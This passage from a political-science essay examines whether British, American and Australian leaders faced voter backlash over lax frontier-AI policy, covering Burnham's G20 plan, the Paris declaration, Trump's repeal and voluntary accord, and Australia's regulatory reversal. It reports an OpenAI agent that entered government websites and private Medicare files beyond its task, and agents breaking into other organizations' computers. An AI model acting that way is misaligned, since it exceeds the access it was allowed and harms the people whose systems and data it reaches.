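Burnham's policy did change that autumn. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could do significant harm. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his aims for the compact, including human control of AI systems, prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. The government had also set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defense, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

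Fear of voters probably had some influence. Burnham had told the United Nations in September, "I know how worried people are," and the Politico journalist Andrew McDonald thought Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue. But Burnham had other reasons to act. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A cyberattack had also just disabled some services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The commentator Tom Ough attributed the change to the attack and the letter. A prime minister unworried about the next election might have reacted similarly.

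Burnham also chose measures that were easy for him. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he said that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The G20 includes the United States, and Trump had told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Britain could therefore be waiting for American agreement for as long as Trump is in office. But Burnham also said that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, so a bill remains possible.

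### The Paris declaration

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit in favor of open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

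Neither government had promised to sign, so neither risked punishment for breaking its word. Any punishment for the decision itself was also likely to be small, because the declaration was not binding and hardly dealt with catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the whole summit a missed opportunity, partly because it paid too little attention to such risks. People who feared an AI catastrophe therefore had little reason to be angry that a government had not signed. In Britain the complaints came mainly from organizations that work on technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, for example, said that the government risked undercutting its credibility on safe AI. Starmer's ratings improved over the next few weeks, probably because of his diplomacy over Ukraine, and any effect of the summit would have been too small to see.

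Burnham's similar refusal in September 2026 to join an initiative on global AI rules caused more trouble. Norway and Finland led the initiative, and more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported it. Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, quotes Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, who called those countries Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason to stay out. Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute gets special access to American models.

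Burnham replied that his G20 plan would bring together such initiatives, including Norway's. He had not felt free to refuse without offering an alternative, which suggests that staying out of international AI agreements had become more awkward since the Paris summit. But the pressure came from colleagues and the press, and there is no sign that many voters had heard of the Norwegian proposal.

### The American repeal

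President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies developing the most powerful systems to notify the government and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed one of the few federal duties on frontier developers, so it fits the definition of lax conduct well.

Trump kept a promise when he repealed Biden's executive order on AI, because the 2024 Republican platform had committed to repealing it. Voters who care about consistency had a reason to approve, as they did when Trump left the Paris climate agreement. Few people would have noticed the repeal, since he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other actions that day. Most Americans disapproved of his handling of AI by the fall of 2026, but no one can tell how much of that disapproval is due to the repeal.

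States have also filled part of the gap. *United States*, Tam's legal guide for AI developers, describes a California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A California voter who worries about frontier AI has less to complain about than one protected only by federal rules. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, voters would have a much clearer grievance against the federal government.

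### The White House accord

Trump spent several weeks in September 2026 dismissing fears about AI. In one post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. On September 29, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI.

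The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, in which each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

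The timing is the best evidence that Trump was worried about voters. The midterms were five weeks away, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that calls for tighter guardrails were growing. A Quinnipiac poll published the same day found that nearly eight in ten voters favored safety over the race to dominate AI, and that Democrats led Republicans by 51 to 39 percent in the House race. The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026) presented the meeting as a response to these concerns. If Trump had seen no political danger in AI, he would have had little reason to hold a public signing for controls he had been calling unnecessary.

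The companies had their own reasons to sign the accord. Their agents had broken into other organizations' computers that summer, and several bipartisan bills in Congress would have required audits, incident reports and testing. The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but until then they could point to the accord as proof that they were already acting. Trump wanted the companies to stay ahead of China, and on the day of the signing he again dismissed calls for more regulation.

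In Texas, Governor Abbott paused data center approvals he had championed, at some risk to his relations with the industry. Trump gave up nothing by signing the accord, since all its duties fall on the companies and the government did not commit to enforcing them. Public worry therefore probably explains why he signed something in late September, in front of cameras, while the industry's interests and his own dislike of regulation explain what he signed. The accord is evidence that he wanted to calm voters, but not that he feared them enough to change his policy.

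The accord did not noticeably calm them, since disapproval of his handling of AI was about as high in October as in late September. In Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment, token action satisfied most people, but their respondents read that the government had passed laws. Americans who saw the accord reported as companies policing themselves may have been less impressed. The Republicans lost both houses, but by late November none of the federal bills had become law. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the election result will lead to legislation.

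### Australia and the Medicare breach

The Australian government proposed compulsory AI rules and then decided against them. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses of AI and on general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese won reelection in May 2025 and left Husic out of his new ministry. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidance, along with a new AI Safety Institute. By then Husic had publicly called for a dedicated AI law. The guardrails were a proposal for consultation, not an election pledge, so dropping them did not clearly break a promise.

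In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data entered three government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It took information that was already public but also got into private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI did not detect this until August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

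Much of the blame fell on OpenAI. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of the Australian Parliament in early October. Albanese's ministers described the company as the offender and themselves as the people who would write the rules. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared AI to a gun and said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded." Chinese officials took a similar position after the Xiaomi crash, letting the carmaker absorb the anger and then announcing stricter standards.

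The Australian government also drew criticism over the breach. In *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Pearlman (2026) writes that the breach exposed gaps in the country's cyber defenses. Emails and texts later revealed delays and worries among officials in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the company formally reported the breach. On November 10 the government published the 18 recommendations of a review into the breach but withheld the findings, which would have been the best official account of its failings.

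Critics could also have blamed the government for shelving the guardrails nine months before the breach became public, but a law on testing and record keeping might not have stopped the agent or made OpenAI report the breach sooner. Voters would also have needed to know what was in a 2024 consultation paper. In Arnold's terms, they could see the harm and the company that caused it, but could not easily trace the harm to a minister's decision.

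Australian policy nevertheless changed substantially in less than two months. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced mandatory safety standards, a new regulator that will evaluate AI models and impose significant penalties, and work on a criminal offense for companies that fail to prevent their systems from doing harm. He called Australia a first mover in these areas, though his government had decided not to act on them 11 months earlier.

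Public opinion is only part of the explanation. Albanese was already calling for AI safeguards before the breach, as Pearlman's title indicates, so the incident probably strengthened and sped up a change that had already begun. The new rules would also fall mostly on foreign companies, which put up little opposition. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech account of Reuters reporting, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian Parliament they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. Strict rules can be popular and have few drawbacks in a country with no frontier developers, so a government may prefer them even if it does not fear losing an election.

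The reversal is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting." The government plans to publish national standards by the end of 2026 and introduce an AI bill in 2027. Federal police have not investigated OpenAI because nobody formally reported a crime, and the company is unlikely to face any penalty. If public attention fades before the bill reaches Parliament, ministers can accept all the recommendations and do less than news coverage led people to expect.

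### What unpunished governments can and cannot show

No leader in these cases is known to have lost office, and no election is known to have turned, because of lax conduct on frontier AI. Britain is the strongest evidence that the political damage has been small, since a government with a large majority left a written promise unfulfilled for more than two years and its critics were mostly legislators and specialists. Paris is weaker evidence because the declaration contained so little that a worried voter would miss. British and Australian voters have not yet had a general election at which to punish their governments for these decisions, and may still do so.

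This record is also subject to the strategic selection bias that Tomz described. Suppose ten governments are considering dropping a rule on AI testing, and voters in four of those countries would punish them severely for it. If the leaders judge their voters correctly, only the other six drop the rule. Someone who studied those six would find no punishment and might conclude that the public doesn't care, even though the threat of punishment had kept the rule in place in the other four.

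Some of the conduct in the three countries looks like restraint of this kind. British ministers kept the AI Security Institute, continued to threaten legislation and did not announce that they had abandoned the manifesto promise. Trump kept a federal center for testing AI, though its budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of the British institute's. These leaders may have feared the latent opinion that a disaster could arouse, or they may have valued the institutes for national security and seen no gain in closing them. The White House's fear of the nuclear freeze movement is known partly because Reagan's former national security adviser described it years later. Memoirs, private polling and official papers might eventually settle the question for AI, but few are public yet.
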